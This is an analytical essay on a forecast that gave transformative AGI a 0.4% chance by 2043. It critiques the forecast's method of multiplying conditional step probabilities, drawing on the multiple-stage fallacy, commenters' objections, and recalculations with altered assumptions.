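| Robots and the $25 limit are unnecessary | 4.2% |
| Robots, the $25 limit and growth in chips and power are unnecessary | 9.0% |

The last two results come from the commenter who thought the contest was about existential danger. They are forecasts of a different event, since an AI that is expensive and has no body can't do nearly all human work. They are also rough, because removing one step can change the probabilities of the others. For instance, the 46% for chips and power is conditional on AI being affordable.

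A step can also be only partly necessary. If AI had a 50% chance of being transformative without good robots, the probability for the robot step would rise from 60% to 80%, and the total would rise to about 0.53%.

Under the essay's definition, the 50% figure should be close to zero because so much human work is physical. Under the looser definition of transformative AI, it could be well above 50%, but then other steps would need new figures too.

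### When the product is the right answer

The chain rule is valid, and multiplying ten conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that all ten events happen. That equals the chance of transformative AGI only if every step is necessary and the ten together are sufficient. The full formula has two parts:

P(outcome) = P(all ten) × P(outcome, given all ten) + P(not all ten) × P(outcome, given not all ten)

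Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect set the second term to zero. This is a risky assumption when the product is so small, because it leaves a 99.6% chance that at least one step fails. If transformative AGI had just a 1% chance of arriving in those cases, the total would more than triple:

0.4% + 99.6% × 1% ≈ 1.4%

This doubt probably applies most to the step that requires AGIs to learn faster than humans. Several commenters thought the step unnecessary, partly because once one AI has learned a skill, developers can copy it to all the others. Sanders defended the step by pointing to the 2043 deadline. Removing it alone raises the estimate to 1.0%, a bigger change than removing the robot step.

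The product can also be too high. None of the ten steps covers how quickly employers adopt AI, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected companies to take years to learn how to use it well. If employers had an 80% chance of adopting it in time once all ten steps had succeeded, the estimate would fall from 0.4% to 0.32%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Two commenters said the essay was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes a forecaster who lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and ends up with a small number.

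His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the idea, allows that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver more likely erred in assuming that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only even odds at each of the next two.

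Yudkowsky blamed three habits:

- Forecasters use unconditional probabilities, or don't raise the later ones enough to reflect the earlier successes.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 99% each give a total of 90%, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 90% gets only 35%.

The first habit can cause a very large error even when every individual estimate looks sensible. Suppose a project has five steps, and nobody knows whether the field is easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of success; if it is hard, each has 30%. With even odds between the two, any one step has a 60% chance, and five of those multiplied together give 7.8%. The correct answer is almost four times as high:

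½ × (90%)⁵ + ½ × (30%)⁵ ≈ 29.6%

Each success is evidence that the field is easy, so the conditional probabilities should rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. A forecaster who knows to raise them but does so only a little will still get an answer that is much too low.

This example also bears on whether the estimate needs error bars. Some readers thought that ten uncertain guesses should make anyone doubt the result. Sanders replied that a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether something will happen, so a confidence interval around it makes little sense. He is right that a bet needs only one number, but uncertainty shared by several steps changes what that number should be.

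The essay's first five steps probably do share some. One commenter thought that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better control of robots looked like parts of a single trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested a way to allow for this: readers who think that some steps stand or fall together should keep the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. Applied to the first five steps, that leaves the 16% for running costs and the 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments:

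16% × 38% ≈ 6%

This is fifteen times the original estimate. It is an extreme case because it assumes that affordable AI guarantees the other four steps, including robot factories.

### Does the method work in practice?

Yudkowsky's evidence that forecasters should avoid the method is thin. He cited Silver's forecast and Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work for him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), pointing out that his probabilities had been conditional and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He thought two examples were too few to show whether the method helps or hurts.

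Kaufman also pointed out that businesses often estimate how many potential customers will buy by multiplying the share that gets through each step, which he thought worked much better than guessing the total. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's text, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

The business example supports the method of multiplying steps more than the essay's probabilities for them. A shop can count how many visitors reach each step, and it gets new data every day. Nobody has such data for the invention of AGI, so the essay's conditional figures depend on how well Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could imagine a world where events they thought unlikely had already happened.

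A week after the essay appeared, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argued that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low answers. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct, and mainly blamed forecasters for not raising conditional probabilities far enough, rather than for missing other routes to the outcome. One reader of the post named the essay as an example and offered a quick proof. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, the chance of not underestimating any stage is 8%. But this proof also multiplies six guesses to get a small number, so it relies on the method it criticizes.

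### Strengths that make up for weaknesses

Christiano's objection applies however people guess. He compared the essay's method to assuming that the sum of five normally distributed quantities can be above its mean only if all five are above theirs. If the quantities are independent, the chance that all five are above their means is one in 32, or about 3%. But the sum is above its mean half the time, because a high value for one quantity can make up for low values of the others. AI may be similar, since very efficient software can make up for mediocre chips.

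Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered, correctly, that this didn't fix the problem. Even if the first four quantities are above their means, the fifth still has a 50% chance of being above its own, so the chain rule gives one in 32 again. That is the correct probability that all five are high, but the total can be high even when some of them aren't.

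Christiano's criticism is less damaging to the steps on cost and chips than it first appears. In the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already averaged over a range of computing needs, which allowed for good software to compensate for poor hardware. When Christiano read that part more closely, he added a note calling some of his criticism unfair. Their 46% for chips and power is also an average over very different cases. Supplying an AGI workforce would be easy if it needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

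Their starting point, the computing power of the human brain, is more doubtful. Christiano thought they had set it far too high, because AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation their estimate implied. Sanders said he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. That would raise the probability of the cost step by 10 to 20 percentage points and bring the total to between 0.65% and 0.90%, an increase roughly as large as the one from removing robots, or larger.

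AI's abilities in 2026 support Christiano. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. If a human costs $25 an hour, the computing equivalent of one brain would have cost about $2.5 million an hour. OpenAI's agents now routinely do research tasks that take a skilled person several days, which no company could afford at anything near that price. For work on a computer, AI seems to need far less computation than the essay's estimate for a brain. That makes 16% look too low for the cost step. It also makes the chip step look more likely, because each AI worker would need fewer chips. It is weaker evidence about physical work, and it doesn't show that factories could supply enough chips for AI to do nearly all human work. Raising the cost step alone to 50% would bring the overall estimate to 1.2%.

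### How the authors defended the method

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these objections. They wrote that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they checked whether they had missed routes to transformative AGI or used unconditional probabilities. They concluded that they had done neither. They argued that their steps didn't depend on a particular algorithm or design. Their one strong assumption was that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips. They also said they had raised some probabilities to reflect success at earlier steps.

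Broadly worded steps do reduce the risk of missing a route, since "cheap, capable robots" covers many kinds of machine. But such a step can still be unnecessary. The claim about conditional probabilities is harder to judge, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have raised their figures, but not by enough.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that high overall probabilities are hard to defend. They wrote that to get barely above 10%, a reader would have to double every software and hardware probability, capping each at 100%, and rule out deliberate slowdowns by humans or AI. But the figures in their table give about 14% for that case. A reader can also reach 10% without treating any step as certain. Raising the probability of each of ten equally likely steps from about 58% to about 79% raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 10%.

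Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, which they offered as evidence that it isn't inherently pessimistic. This shows that multiplying many steps can produce a high number, but not that the steps are necessary. With nearly eighty years available, they gave most steps 90% or more, and an unnecessary step barely lowers the answer at 99% but cuts it by more than half at 46%.

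In an appendix, *Why 0.4% may be less confident than it seems*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the future to a weighted 20-sided die. Someone who doesn't know the weighting should put the chance of rolling a 20 nearer 5% than 50%. They then listed 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI and two ways to reach it, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2 in 22, or 9%. As they admitted, a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91%. The appendix gives a fair reason not to treat 50% as the natural starting point, but no reason to prefer 0.4% to 4%.

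In one of the two successful scenarios, AI speeds up research until it leads to AGI, which then improves itself and builds robot bodies. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought of this route, although none of the ten steps is devoted to it. Sanders repeatedly asked critics to name the routes he had missed and to supply their own probabilities.

### Adding events that speed AI up

One commenter noted that five of the essay's steps cover things that could delay transformative AGI, and none cover surprises that could hasten it. Christiano had made a similar point about war, which he saw as one consideration that lengthens the wait and should be weighed against others that shorten it.

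The commenter proposed three accelerating events:

- Countries race to build AGI, as they once raced to build nuclear weapons.
- An expensive superintelligent AI makes key scientific breakthroughs.
- An economic boom pours money into AI.

He kept the essay's own figures, which give a 1% chance that the world is on track for transformative AGI by 2043 and a 38% chance that nothing then derails it. He supposed that each accelerating event had a 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on track. The chance that at least one does so is

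1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

and the total becomes

1% × 38% + 99% × 14% ≈ 14%

That is more than 30 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the new events. Even at 1% each, they raise the total to about 3%.

Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly given these scenarios any probability. He said that doing so produces much higher numbers and that this was "very reasonable", but he didn't endorse the 5% figures.

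There are good reasons to think 14% is too high. As the commenter recognised, a world off track may be decades behind, so a boom or a race might not be enough for it to catch up. His calculation also assumes that worlds that get back on track avoid war, pandemics and the other derailments. If they have the same 38% chance of avoiding them, the total falls to about 6%, or to 1.5% if each accelerating event has a 1% chance of happening.

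Some double counting is likely too, since the essay's conditional figures already assume that early AGI attracts investment and speeds up research. A list of accelerating events can also mislead in the same way as a list of obstacles. The EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this opposite error. Twenty independent events at 5% each would give a 64% chance that at least one occurs, so an enthusiast could make almost any outcome look likely by adding more events to the list.

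The model remains useful because it shows how fragile the 0.4% estimate is. To rule out even a chance of a few percent, a forecaster has to be very sure that nothing unexpected will help transformative AI arrive by 2043.

The derailments matter less, since removing all five would raise the estimate only to about 1%. The same commenter argued that a war over Taiwan would do less damage if companies had already expanded chip production elsewhere, as an earlier step requires, and Sanders called this "a great criticism". Erich Grunewald, another commenter, thought perhaps one severe financial crisis in ten would derail transformative AGI, compared with the essay's one in two. Changing the depression step to match raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

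### Why robots matter more through research

The robot objection has a small direct effect because it changes only one step. Its indirect effect could be much larger. If AI without a body can automate research and development, as Christiano expected, it could improve algorithms, training methods, chips, factories and robots together. Raising the robot step by half, from 60% to 90%, gives 0.6%. Raising each of the first five steps by half gives

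0.40% × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The essay's figures allow for help from better narrow AI and from expensive AGI. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wouldn't assume that AGI had helped build the computing power needed to train the first AGI. Sanders called that assumption "putting the cart before the horse". Grunewald replied that if transformative AGI is coming by 2043, very useful AI should already exist in 2030 and 2035. Sanders agreed, and said he expected such AI to speed up research at roughly the same rate as better computer tools already had.

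Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their case for gradual acceleration mainly on history. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuelled them, and that engineers used computers to design better chips, yet neither caused a sudden explosion of growth. In both cases, people still did most of the inventing. If AI takes over much of that work, these precedents become a weaker guide, and all five technical probabilities should rise.
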